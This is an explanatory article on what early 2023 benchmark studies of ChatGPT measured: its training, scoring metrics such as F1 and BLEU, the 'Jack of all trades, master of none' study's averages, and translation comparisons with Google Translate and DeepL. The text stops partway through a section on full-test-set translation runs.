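# What Early Benchmark Studies of ChatGPT Showed About Its Abilities, and What They Did Not

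## What ChatGPT was and how researchers scored it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. A user types a request in ordinary language and the program writes an answer. Researchers in language technology soon began giving it the tests they already used on their own systems, such as translating sentences, sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and screening posts for signs of depression. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test items together with a rule for scoring them. The researchers' papers included conclusions such as "a good translator" or "master of none". These are capability claims, which are general statements about what a system can do, inferred from particular test results. How far to trust such a claim depends on how the system works and how the researchers obtained the score.

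### From predicting text to following instructions

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the model predicts each next token in a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. After this training alone, the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since the web pages it was trained on contain both.

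A second stage of training, described in OpenAI's launch post (OpenAI, 2022), turned the text-continuer into a chatbot that responds to requests. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. It then adjusted the chatbot through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, so that its replies scored higher on the reward model. OpenAI had used nearly the same method on InstructGPT, an earlier model for following written instructions.

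ChatGPT's reward during training followed the trainers' preferences, and OpenAI acknowledged that this stage had no "source of truth" for checking answers, so a fluent wrong answer could score well. The trainers also preferred longer replies, which made the chatbot wordy, a problem when a benchmark requires a one-word answer. OpenAI's launch post also warned that rephrasing a prompt slightly, or just repeating it, could change the result.

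### The releases of late 2022 and early 2023

At launch, ChatGPT was free to anyone with an OpenAI account. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quoted OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman calling it an "early demo of what's possible." For the first three months, people could use it only through the web page, so every test item had to go through a chat window, which favoured small tests.

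On 1 March 2023 OpenAI opened a programming interface (API) to ChatGPT, which let researchers' software send prompts and collect the answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reported. OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand tokens, so ten thousand test items of a hundred tokens each, counting both prompt and answer, cost two dollars.

OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described gpt-3.5-turbo as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". The name gpt-3.5-turbo referred to whichever version OpenAI recommended at the time, and the company had already scheduled the next change for April. Researchers who wanted a fixed version could request gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI promised to support until at least 1 June. A paper that names only "ChatGPT" doesn't show which version the researchers tested. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would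 stop training on API data unless the customer opted in, which affects whether test questions sent through the API could leak into training data.

Two weeks later, on 14 March, OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model, for paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 scored higher than the existing ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam. Subscribers could use it at once, but developers had to join a waiting list for API access. The name "ChatGPT" became even more ambiguous, because a score reported under it could now come from either model.

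The 2023 scores are out of date because ChatGPT, as of late 2026, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 series. The October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol for the more expensive ones. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol began reaching the main chat tab on 24 November.

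### Why a general chatbot posed a new question

Most of the systems that ChatGPT was compared with in these tests were built for a single task. To build a sentiment classifier, for example, researchers take a few thousand reviews that people have labelled positive or negative and divide them into two parts. They train an existing language model further on the first part, which makes it a fine-tuned model, and test it on the second. The score measures how well the model learned this task from these examples. Researchers don't test the classifier on other tasks, such as translation, because it can only output sentiment labels.

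ChatGPT could attempt any task that someone could put into words. The earlier InstructGPT also took written instructions, but ChatGPT was the one that everybody could try. A researcher could test it zero-shot, with only an instruction, or few-shot, with a handful of solved examples placed in the prompt before the test item. Unlike fine-tuning, neither method changes the model. Researchers therefore asked whether ChatGPT could do a task on request without being trained for it specifically, and how close it came to systems trained for that task.

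Comparing ChatGPT with specialised systems on existing datasets can be unfair to either side. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* that dividing a dataset into training and test parts protects the test only if the system has never seen the test part, which outsiders cannot assume of a closed model whose training text is unknown. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *GPTEval* that the specialised system has often trained on data from the same dataset as the test, so it could learn how those annotators distinguished the labels, while ChatGPT had to guess this from the instruction.

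### One film review, from dataset to published claim

A dataset of film reviews might contain the sentence "The plot is thin, but the two leads are a joy to watch," which annotators had labeled positive. That recorded answer is called the gold label. It counts as correct in the test, even if another reader would call the review mixed.

The researcher writes a prompt, which is the whole text sent to the model. For example, it might be "Is this film review positive or negative? Answer with one word," followed by the review. There is no standard wording, so another researcher might put the review first or allow "neutral" as a third answer.

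A trained classifier always returns one of its two labels, but ChatGPT returns free text that someone has to turn into a label. The reply may be just the word "Positive", or it may say that the review is not entirely negative, since the writer enjoyed the performances, and that the overall tone is favourable. A script that searches for the first "positive" or "negative" will find "negative" in the longer reply and record an error, where a human reader would have accepted the answer. Other replies contain no usable label, such as one that calls the review balanced. The researcher can count these as wrong, ask again or leave them out, and the choice affects the result. If 870 of 1,000 answers match the gold labels and 40 are unusable, the score is 87% with the 40 counted as errors and 90.6% (870 of 960) without them.

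A score of 87% means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline can be a trivial rule, such as always giving the most common label, a fine-tuned model, or the state of the art, which is the best published result for the dataset. The choice of baseline can greatly affect how good a score looks. Mao and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues in which ChatGPT had to extract names, relations and events from text. In its basic form, ChatGPT scored much lower than systems with full supervised training but much higher than baselines that had learned from 50 examples or fewer. A report of that experiment could accurately have described ChatGPT as far behind or far ahead, depending on the baseline.

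The last step is to summarize the result in the abstract. The researcher has observed that one version of ChatGPT, on certain dates and with a certain prompt, gave the recorded label for 87% of these reviews. In the abstract, the researcher may write that ChatGPT is good at sentiment analysis. This broader claim is more useful if it is true, but it assumes that other reviews, prompt wordings and later versions would have given much the same result, and the experiment did not test any of those.

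### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The 87% above is an accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Accuracy is easy to understand but very misleading when one class is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 posts are positive and 90 are negative. If System A always answers "negative", its accuracy is 90%, although it finds none of the positive posts.

Precision and recall bring this out, because researchers compute them for each class separately. For the positive class, precision is the share of the system's "positive" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly positive posts that the system finds. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

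F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, and each class counts equally no matter how few items it has.

For comparison, let system B find 6 of the 10 positive posts and wrongly mark 8 of the negative ones as positive.

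| System and class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negative | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/90 = 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A, positive | no such answers, scored as 0 | 0/10 = 0 | 0 |
| B, negative | 82/86 = 0.95 | 82/90 = 0.91 | 0.93 |
| B, positive | 6/14 = 0.43 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.50 |

System A has a macro F1 of about 0.47 and an accuracy of 90%, while system B has a macro F1 of about 0.72 and an accuracy of 88%. B is better for finding the rare posts, but a paper that reports only accuracy would rank A higher. The drawback of macro F1 is that a few items in the rare class carry a lot of weight. If B found just one more positive post, its macro F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.75.

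*Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a test by Kuzman and colleagues that shows this gap. ChatGPT sorted texts by genre with an accuracy of 0.72 and a macro F1 of 0.66. The survey also describes a test in which Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from a collection of implicit hate speech. It recognised 636 of them, or 80%. This figure is a recall, because every tweet in the sample had the same gold label. A program that answered "hateful" every time would have scored 100%, and the test does not measure how often ChatGPT would have labelled a harmless tweet hateful. When Huang and colleagues had crowd workers judge the remaining 159 tweets afresh, their judgements were consistent with ChatGPT's, which suggests that some of the gold labels were wrong.

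These measures suit tasks with a short list of possible answers. Translation and recommendation need other measures because a sentence has many good translations and a shopper may like many products.

### How many studies, and on what

By 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the preprint server arXiv held 194 papers that mentioned it, according to a 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues. Most of them were about language processing. The count includes papers on ethics and possible uses, so fewer than 194 were benchmark studies.

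Mao and colleagues cover dialogue, translation, summarisation, emotion and personality detection, fact extraction from text, and several kinds of reasoning. They also cover university subjects, where ChatGPT was usually compared with a class of students. On a computer science exam it earned 20.5 of 40 points, while 200 students averaged 23.9. In first-year physics it scored 53%, enough for course credit but below the average needed to graduate. On the closed questions of two chemistry exams it got 44% right, compared with the students' average of 69%.

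In the 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues sort the language tasks into seven categories: classification, generation, sequence labelling (tagging words in a text, for instance as names), information retrieval, parsing, reasoning and multilingual work. They score ChatGPT on twenty example tasks: 0 if it did worse than the state of the art, 0.5 if it did about as well, and 1 if it did better. Half of the scores are 0. The table is useful, but some of its scores are poorly supported. Liu and colleagues give ChatGPT a 1 for sentiment in conversations, but they report only that it was comparable to supervised models on two of three datasets. Two of the four 1s in information retrieval are based only on papers dated 2022, which are very unlikely to have tested ChatGPT because it came out on 30 November of that year.

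## One chatbot tested on many public datasets

The surveys combine results that separate teams obtained in different ways. In 2023, four teams each tried to get a broad picture from a single study by testing ChatGPT on items from many public datasets and comparing its scores with those of earlier systems. The phrase "master of none" comes from one of these studies, which summarized results on 25 tasks as a single average.

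### The four studies

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on 23 datasets for *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. Because they had access only through the chat window, they sampled between 30 and 200 items for each task. The tasks ranged from summarising and dialogue to spotting false claims about COVID-19. ChatGPT averaged 63.4% on 634 reasoning questions of ten kinds, and the researchers called it an "unreliable reasoner".

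Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, ran their tests through the API in June 2023, which let them use much larger test sets, with 56 to 3,453 items. Of their 20 datasets, 13 test some form of reasoning. They compared ChatGPT with trained systems and with text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI offered to developers. ChatGPT was better than text-davinci-003 at arithmetic, dialogue and sentiment, and often worse at commonsense and symbolic puzzles.

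Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) ran by far the largest test, covering 140 tasks, in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*. ChatGPT scored impressively on several benchmarks, but they judged that it was still far from solving many challenging tasks reliably. They also found that it could follow a prompt containing several separate questions, an ability they saw mostly in ChatGPT and other models trained to follow instructions.

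*ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks with more than 38,000 prompts. It gives ChatGPT's score and the best system's score for every task, so readers can redo the calculations. It also reports several checks on the results.

### Twenty-five tasks and one average

Kocoń and colleagues at Wrocław University of Science and Technology tested how well ChatGPT analyses texts, rather than how well it writes. Nine of their tasks are about what a text means, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The other sixteen are about how readers respond to a text, such as whether they find it funny, offensive or sad. The team picked many of the tasks because it expected ChatGPT to get them wrong. People often disagree about emotion and offence, but OpenAI had chosen InstructGPT's human trainers partly for how closely their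 judgements matched those of its own researchers.

OpenAI had not yet opened its API, so the team sent prompts through unofficial software and a pool of user accounts. OpenAI temporarily blocked an account after about 50 prompts an hour, so for many tasks the team used a sample of about 1,000 items. In a typical prompt, the team asked ChatGPT whether a comment was "aggressive" or "non-aggressive" and told it to answer with a list that a program could read. The team corrected typos such as "negaitiv", extracted labels from full sentences and dropped answers that were not among the permitted labels. Dropping these answers instead of counting them as errors favours ChatGPT only slightly, because no task had more than 28 of them.

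For 14 tasks the team ran the comparison system itself, and for 11 it took a published score. It then expressed ChatGPT's shortfall as a share of the best system's score:

loss = 100% × (best system − ChatGPT) / best system

ChatGPT scored below the best system on all 25 tasks, by between 4% and 71%. On a set of Polish consumer reviews, for example, the best system scored 76.4 and ChatGPT scored 44.1, which is 42.3% lower.

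| Tasks | ChatGPT, average score | Best systems, average score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 56.5 | 73.7 | 25.5% |
| 8 on emotion | 28.4 | 60.3 | 52.6% |
| 17 others | 69.7 | 80.0 | 12.8% |

Most scores are macro F1, and four tasks use accuracy. The study's most informative result is the difference between the last two rows. On tasks unrelated to emotion, ChatGPT scored within about ten points of the best systems without any training on those tasks.

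### How the choice of tasks moves the average

Five of the 25 rows use one dataset, GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. In one row, ChatGPT had to name the emotions recorded for a comment. In the other four, it had to predict a particular annotator's labels after seeing zero, one, two or three comments labelled by that annotator. The five losses range from 51.6% to 71.3%, and in three of the rows ChatGPT is compared with the same published score of 66.1.

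Counting GoEmotions once lowers the average loss from 25.5% to about 17.9%. Kocoń and colleagues do not report the lower figure, which is recalculated here from their table. The 25 losses in the table add up to 637.6, and the four single-annotator GoEmotions rows contribute 261.5 of that sum. Without those rows, the average is (637.6 − 261.5) / 21. Two other datasets appear twice, in a general and a single-annotator version, and counting them once as well gives an average of 18.0%.

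Counting GoEmotions once lowers the average loss on the emotion tasks from 52.6% to 39.8%, which is still three times the loss on the others. The finding that ChatGPT did relatively badly on emotion therefore does not depend on the repeated rows, but the headline figure of 25.5% does. The corrected figure of 17.9% can't be taken as the true value either, because there is no master list of language tasks from which a team could draw a fair sample. Choosing more inference tasks and fewer emotion tasks would have lowered the figure further.

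The formula can also give a larger loss for a smaller gap in points. On spam detection, ChatGPT trailed the best system by about 17 points, a loss of about 17%. On choosing an emoji for a tweet, it trailed by 14 points, but the loss was 43.5% because the best system scored only 32.2.

The formula also measures loss from a score of zero, although guessing usually scores well above zero. On a sarcasm dataset with two nearly equal classes, ChatGPT's macro F1 was 49.9, about what coin tosses would score. The best system scored 53.6, so the loss is only 6.9%, the third smallest in the table. Ranking ChatGPT's abilities by loss would therefore put detecting sarcasm near the top. The formula also understates the gap on a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. ChatGPT's accuracy was 64.6% and the best system's was 74.0%, a loss of 12.7%. Measured from the 50% that guessing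 would score, the loss would be 39%.

For these reasons, the table can't serve as a ranking of abilities. Kocoń and colleagues warn that scores on different tasks are hard to compare, since ten points may be much harder to gain on one task than on another. They also report that losses were larger on harder tasks, with a correlation of 0.46. However, they define difficulty by the best system's score, which is also used to calculate the loss.

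### The study's own checks

After OpenAI opened its API, Kocoń and colleagues tried new prompts on four of the tasks, for example by giving ChatGPT a persona or presenting the task as a game. On the Polish reviews, the best new prompt raised the score from 44.1 to 58.9, which would cut the loss from 42% to 23%. Another new prompt lowered it to 38.6. On a sentence-inference dataset called RTE, all four new prompts scored between 75.1 and 81.2, below the original prompt's 88.1. The gap to the best system on RTE had been only four points, so changing the prompt shifted ChatGPT's score by more than the difference the study was measuring.

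The team had also switched to the official API and added a separate message that sets the chatbot's behaviour, so these trials do not isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. Isolating it would take experiments that change only the prompt. But the trials still show that each row in the table records how ChatGPT did with one prompt, and that another prompt could have made the result much better or worse.

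The team also repeated one task, SQuAD, after a week. Its questions are about short passages, and some can't be answered from the passage. With the same prompts in the same order, accuracy went from 56.5% to 55.4% and F1 from 69.2 to 68.7. These scores changed little, but the number of unanswerable questions ChatGPT recognised fell from 76 to 64 out of 300. The team had sent many items in the same conversation, so earlier questions could have influenced later answers. When it opened a new conversation for every question, accuracy dropped to 53.6%. This suggests that the influence was small on this dataset, but the team did not run the check on the other 24 tasks.

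The researchers rated how likely it was that ChatGPT had seen each dataset's test items during training, from 0 (impossible) to 3 (highly probable). Thirteen tasks got a 3 and ten got a 2. They also asked ChatGPT, which is weak evidence because a language model has no record of its training data. The losses in the table average 14.9% for the tasks rated 3 and 38.0% for those rated 2, as one would expect if exposure had helped. But the second group includes all four single-annotator GoEmotions rows, and without them its average is 19.7%, so most of the apparent effect of exposure comes from that one repeated dataset.

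The one task rated 0 for likely exposure used a new collection of Polish opinions that the team had annotated for emotion but not yet published. ChatGPT's loss on it was 21.8%, the smallest of the eight emotion tasks and much smaller than its loss on GoEmotions, which the team thought ChatGPT had very probably seen. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in language and number of labels, but it makes it hard to attribute ChatGPT's poor emotion scores to a lack of exposure to the test data. The ratings are also only informed guesses, and checking directly for leaked data requires other methods.

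When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI limited users to 25 prompts every three hours, so Kocoń and colleagues tried it on only five tasks, with the same prompts as before:

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 88.1 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 81.7 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.2 | 76.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 25.6 | 23.1 | 52.8 |
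| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 44.1 | 41.0 | 76.4 |

The stronger model scored higher on the three tasks about meaning and slightly lower on the two about emotion and sentiment. On the Polish reviews, a new prompt had raised the score by almost 15 points, but using the stronger model with the old prompt did not raise it. Results on these tasks probably suffered in part because the prompt did not specify what the annotators had meant by their labels.

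In the last check, a psychologist and a linguist, both experienced annotators, looked at 100 cases from each of four datasets in which ChatGPT had disagreed with the gold label. They could accept either answer, both or neither. On GoEmotions they accepted 73% of ChatGPT's answers and 61% of the gold labels. One comment was "You're welcome", which the dataset's annotators had marked as gratitude and ChatGPT as neutral. On a dataset of unhealthy online conversations, the experts accepted 81% of ChatGPT's answers and 43% of the gold labels. They accepted the gold labels more often than ChatGPT's answers on aggression (68% to 51%) and tweet sentiment (69% to 55%). The experts saw only disagreements, so these figures don't measure ChatGPT's overall accuracy, but they show that many of the answers counted against it on emotion were defensible readings of an ambiguous text.

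### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

All four teams found that ChatGPT could attempt nearly every task but usually did worse than systems trained for that task. Three of them also found it good at judging whether one statement follows from another. It scored in the high eighties on the RTE dataset in two studies, and Bang and colleagues counted 28 correct answers out of 30 on EntailmentBank, a dataset of deductions from stated facts.

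The evidence for the two best-known weak spots is narrower. Kocoń and colleagues found that ChatGPT was weak at recognising fine-grained emotions, which the other broad studies didn't test in the same detail. The evidence on sequence tagging, which means labelling individual words in a text, comes mainly from Qin and colleagues. On a standard dataset for finding names in news text, ChatGPT had an F1 of 53.2, against 94.6 for the best trained system. It scored 87.2 on names of people, but only 4.1 on a category called "miscellaneous". In both the emotion and tagging tasks, the annotators followed detailed conventions that a short instruction leaves out.

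Some datasets appear in more than one study, which makes it possible to see how much the verdict depends on the team.

| Dataset | Study | Items | ChatGPT | Best earlier result used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Kocoń and colleagues | 999 | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Qin and colleagues | 1,319 | 78.9% | 63.1% |
| RTE, sentence inference | Kocoń and colleagues | 277 | 88.1 (macro F1) | 92.1 |
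| RTE, sentence inference | Qin and colleagues | 277 | 85.9% | 95.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | Bang and colleagues | 30 | 90.0% | none given |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | Qin and colleagues | 1,221 | 73.7% | 82.3% |

On school mathematics, each study compared ChatGPT with a different earlier result. ChatGPT scored 12 points lower in one comparison and 16 points higher in the other. Its own scores in the two studies differed by less than eight points, so most of the reversal comes from the choice of earlier result. On RTE, the two teams used the same number of items and got similar scores, but the gap between ChatGPT and the best system was four points in one study and ten in the other.

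Bang and colleagues called ChatGPT surprisingly good on everyday knowledge, while Qin and colleagues found it slightly worse than text-davinci-003. If ChatGPT's true rate was 73.7%, it would get 27 or more of 30 questions right by chance about 3% of the time. Chance could explain the difference, but the prompts and model versions also differed and probably contributed to it.

The two teams also differ on mathematics, which Bang and colleagues reported as a weakness and Qin and colleagues as a strength, but they used different tests. Most of the arithmetic datasets that Qin and colleagues used consist of school-level word problems. Bang and colleagues used 30 items from a broader mathematics dataset, and their paper reports 13 correct answers in a table but 7 in the text.

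Readers could easily overlook such details. The 2023 survey by Liu, Han and colleagues reviewed these two teams' findings and concluded that ChatGPT is "a qualified general-purpose model", although Qin and colleagues had written that it was still far from a perfect generalist.

### An untrained generalist against trained specialists

Nearly all of these verdicts come from comparing ChatGPT, which got only an instruction, with systems that researchers had trained for the task. This comparison is useful in practice, because someone who has labelled data and needs to sort texts wants to know which tool makes fewer mistakes, however it learned. Specialised models were also cheaper and faster in early 2023. Kocoń and colleagues managed two to three thousand prompts a day, while a specialised model on a single graphics card could process millions of texts in that time.

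The comparison is much less convincing as a measure of ability because, as Mao and colleagues pointed out, the specialist had learned the annotators' conventions and ChatGPT had to guess them. In Qin and colleagues' example from the name-finding task, ChatGPT marked "Bowling" as a miscellaneous name, while the annotators had not marked it at all. A person given the same short instruction might well have done the same as ChatGPT. Unfamiliar conventions can't fully explain the gap, though, because ChatGPT also scored only 51.4 on names of organisations, where the convention is easier to guess and a trained system reached 91.9. The comparison may also have favoured ChatGPT in one respect, since it may have seen some of the test items.

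In their summary table, Qin and colleagues compare ChatGPT with "fine-tuning" results, but not all of these come from systems trained for the task. For the 13 reasoning datasets, their other tables list the same numbers as few-shot results for PaLM and Codex, two large language models from Google and OpenAI that were given solved examples in the prompt. ChatGPT beat them on four of the 13. Only the results for the other seven datasets come from systems trained for the task, and ChatGPT did worse on all seven. By the formula of Kocoń and colleagues, its loss on those seven ranges from 3.9% for the sentiment of film reviews to 43.8% for finding names.

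A user without labelled data can't train a specialist model, so the relevant comparison is with other untrained models. Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT beat earlier untrained models in 9 of 13 comparisons, though one win, on summarising news, was by 35.29 to 35.27. They also counted wins against trained systems on four datasets, but their results table shows only three. One of these is EntailmentBank, where the trained system scored 86.5% on the full test set. ChatGPT was tested on a sample of 30 questions, and its lead amounts to two of them.

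How well ChatGPT compares with fine-tuned models also depends on which model it is compared with. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (2023) found that ChatGPT, given only an instruction, roughly matched a fine-tuned version of BERT-base, a small and fairly old language model. With more elaborate prompts, it beat the stronger RoBERTa-large on some tasks, but not on average, and it stayed behind the best systems of the time.

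ChatGPT often did better when prompted differently, so none of these scores is an upper limit on what it could do. Bang and colleagues gave it 30 simple puzzles that required generalising from examples, and it solved none of them. When they asked for a reasonable inference, it solved 20. On GSM8K, Qin and colleagues got 23.8% when they asked for the answer directly and 78.9% when they first told ChatGPT to think step by step. Feedback from the user could also help. When Bang and colleagues had ChatGPT draw 50 national flags by writing graphics code, the share without errors rose from 4% to 24% after two rounds of corrections. For summaries of chat conversations, a follow-up request for a shorter version improved the overlap with the reference summaries by eight points, whereas Qin and colleagues saw a slight drop when they put a 25-word limit in the original instruction.

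The most direct way to settle the dispute would have been to train ChatGPT on the same examples as the specialist models and test it again. Kocoń and colleagues named this as an open question, but OpenAI did not yet offer a way to train ChatGPT on new examples.

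## Translation compared with commercial services

The broad studies mostly compared ChatGPT with research systems, but for translation, researchers could compare it with products that people already used every day. In *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Tencent AI Lab did this within weeks of the launch, and to their knowledge they were the first. They compared ChatGPT with Google Translate, DeepL and Tencent's own TranSmart.

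### Fifty sentences through the chat window

Jiao and colleagues tested the ChatGPT version of 16 December 2022. Because they had to use ChatGPT through its web page, they tested only 50 random sentences from each test set. Most of their results come from Flores-101, a collection of 1,012 sentences available in 101 languages. They tested all twelve translation directions between German, English, Romanian and Chinese.

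To find a prompt, the team asked ChatGPT for ten "concise prompts or templates that can make you translate" and condensed its suggestions into three. On Chinese to English, the three prompts scored 23.25, 24.54 and 24.73 on a measure called BLEU, and Google scored 31.66. The team used the highest-scoring prompt in its later tests. Choosing the prompt on the same 50 sentences used for the comparison slightly favoured ChatGPT, but it still scored almost seven points below Google.

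### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, which dates from 2002, compares a machine translation with a reference, meaning a translation written by a person. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram that the machine repeats counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score, usually multiplied by 100, is

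BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the machine translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c and r are the lengths of the machine translation and the reference.

One of the German sentences in the study was "Haben wir noch Nudeln?" The reference was "Do we still have noodles?", and ChatGPT produced exactly that, for a score of 100. Google's version was "Do we still have pasta?", which is also correct, since *Nudeln* covers both. With the question mark counted as a word, its score works out as follows:

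| Length of run | Runs in Google's version | Found in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The four precisions multiply to 0.083, and the fourth root of that is 0.537. Both versions have six words, so BP is 1 and Google scores 53.7. It loses almost half the points for one acceptable synonym, because no run of words containing "pasta" matches the reference.

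DeepL wrote "Do we have any noodles left?", arguably the most natural English of the three. It shares no run of three words with the reference, so it scores 0 on its own. A program that stopped after "Do we still have" would score 60.7, more than either of the two correct translations, because every run of words in it matches the reference and the brevity penalty takes off only 39%.

Researchers don't normally score single sentences this way. They add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, which evens out much of the luck with synonyms. More of that luck remains in a score based on fifty sentences than in one based on a thousand. A BLEU score also means little outside its own language direction and test set. Google's scores on the Flores sentences ranged from 21.68 for Chinese to German to 50.12 for Romanian to English, but this doesn't mean that its Romanian to English translations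 were more than twice as good.

### The scores against Google Translate

ChatGPT scored close to Google Translate on German to English (43.71 against 45.04). It was well behind on Chinese to English (24.73 against 31.66) and even further behind on English to Romanian (24.85 against 46.03). Jiao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT could compete on European languages with plenty of training text, but lagged on languages that had little text or were very different from English. They suggested that ChatGPT had seen too little Romanian to write it well.

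The same study's results from German into Romanian make this explanation doubtful, because ChatGPT scored 33.38 and Google 33.31. If ChatGPT wrote poor Romanian, it should have scored well below Google there too. English should also have been an easier language to translate from than German. Something probably went wrong with those 50 translations from English. ChatGPT occasionally ran several translations together on one line, which could lower the score that much, though the paper doesn't report that this happened from English into Romanian.

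Jiao and colleagues also tested texts that were harder or less tidy than Flores. ChatGPT trailed Google by 4.6 points on German medical abstracts and by 7.4 on Reddit comments translated from English into Japanese. On German sentences from a speech collection, it scored 44.59 to Google's 42.91. The team interpreted the higher score as a sign that a chatbot writes more natural spoken language, but their noodles example, which comes from this collection, shows how ChatGPT could also gain points by happening to match the reference translation's wording.

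### Translating by way of English

For distant languages, Jiao and colleagues had ChatGPT translate each sentence into English and then into the target language, in one reply. They used the 31 January 2023 version for this, and had to repeat the direct translations because OpenAI had updated the chatbot in the meantime.

| Method | German to Chinese | Romanian to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, December version | 34.46 | 30.84 |
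| Direct, January version | 30.76 | 27.51 |
| Through English, January version | 34.68 | 34.19 |
| Google Translate | 38.71 | 39.05 |

Translating through English first raised the score by 3.9 points for German to Chinese and 6.7 for Romanian to Chinese. The team found that direct translation had left out some source words and that going through English restored many of them. But for German, the gain only made up for what direct translation had lost since December, so the new method scored barely higher than direct translation had then. The drop in the direct score may not be entirely due to the update, because the team noticed that the same request could produce different translations.

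### GPT-4 and the changed title

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Jiao and colleagues reran six translation directions with it and changed their paper's title to "Is ChatGPT A Good Translator? Yes With GPT-4 As The Engine".

| Direction | Google | DeepL | Tencent | ChatGPT, December | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 45.04 | 49.23 | – | 43.71 | 46.00 |
| English to German | 41.16 | 41.46 | – | 38.87 | 45.73 |
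| Chinese to English | 31.66 | 31.22 | 29.69 | 24.73 | 28.50 |
| English to Chinese | 43.58 | 44.31 | 46.06 | 38.27 | 42.50 |
| German to Chinese | 38.71 | 40.46 | 40.66 | 34.46 | 38.16 |
| Romanian to Chinese | 39.05 | 38.95 | – | 30.84 | 37.84 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the December ChatGPT in all six directions tested. It beat Google in both directions between German and English but scored below it in the other four. It had the highest score only from English to German, and all three commercial services beat it from Chinese to English. The team did not rerun English to Romanian, where ChatGPT had done worst. Going by the table alone, the title could fairly have said that GPT-4 was close to the commercial services in those six directions.

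The better evidence for the title's claim comes from a small human evaluation. Three annotators compared English translations of the 50 Chinese sentences by Google, ChatGPT and GPT-4, shown in shuffled order without the systems' names. Counting ties, they ranked GPT-4 first on 32 sentences, Google on 20 and ChatGPT on 11. They found 7 mistranslations in GPT-4's output, 16 in Google's and 23 in ChatGPT's. The annotators preferred GPT-4 even though its BLEU score for Chinese-to-English translation was three points lower than Google's.

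The paper's examples help explain this. A Chinese sentence spelled out the name of a form of tuberculosis. The reference and Google used the English abbreviation XDR-TB, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote "extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis", which is correct but matches nothing in the reference. In another sentence, ChatGPT wrote "American Public Broadcasting System" for PBS, the American broadcaster. The S stands for "Service", so this was an error and a lower score was fair. On sentences shorter than 15 words, where one such phrase makes up much of the text, ChatGPT scored 15.4 and Google 34.2.

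The human ranking is a good reason to distrust the BLEU table, but it covers only 50 sentences in one translation direction. It can't support a general "yes" for the other directions, let alone for languages the team didn't test.

### The same comparison with all 1,012 sentences

In *Towards Making the Most of ChatGPT for Machine Translation*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2023) had API access, so they could run the whole Flores test set. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 with nearly the same prompt and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in word choice. The chat window had no temperature setting. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the English-to-Chinese score by 3.7 BLEU points.

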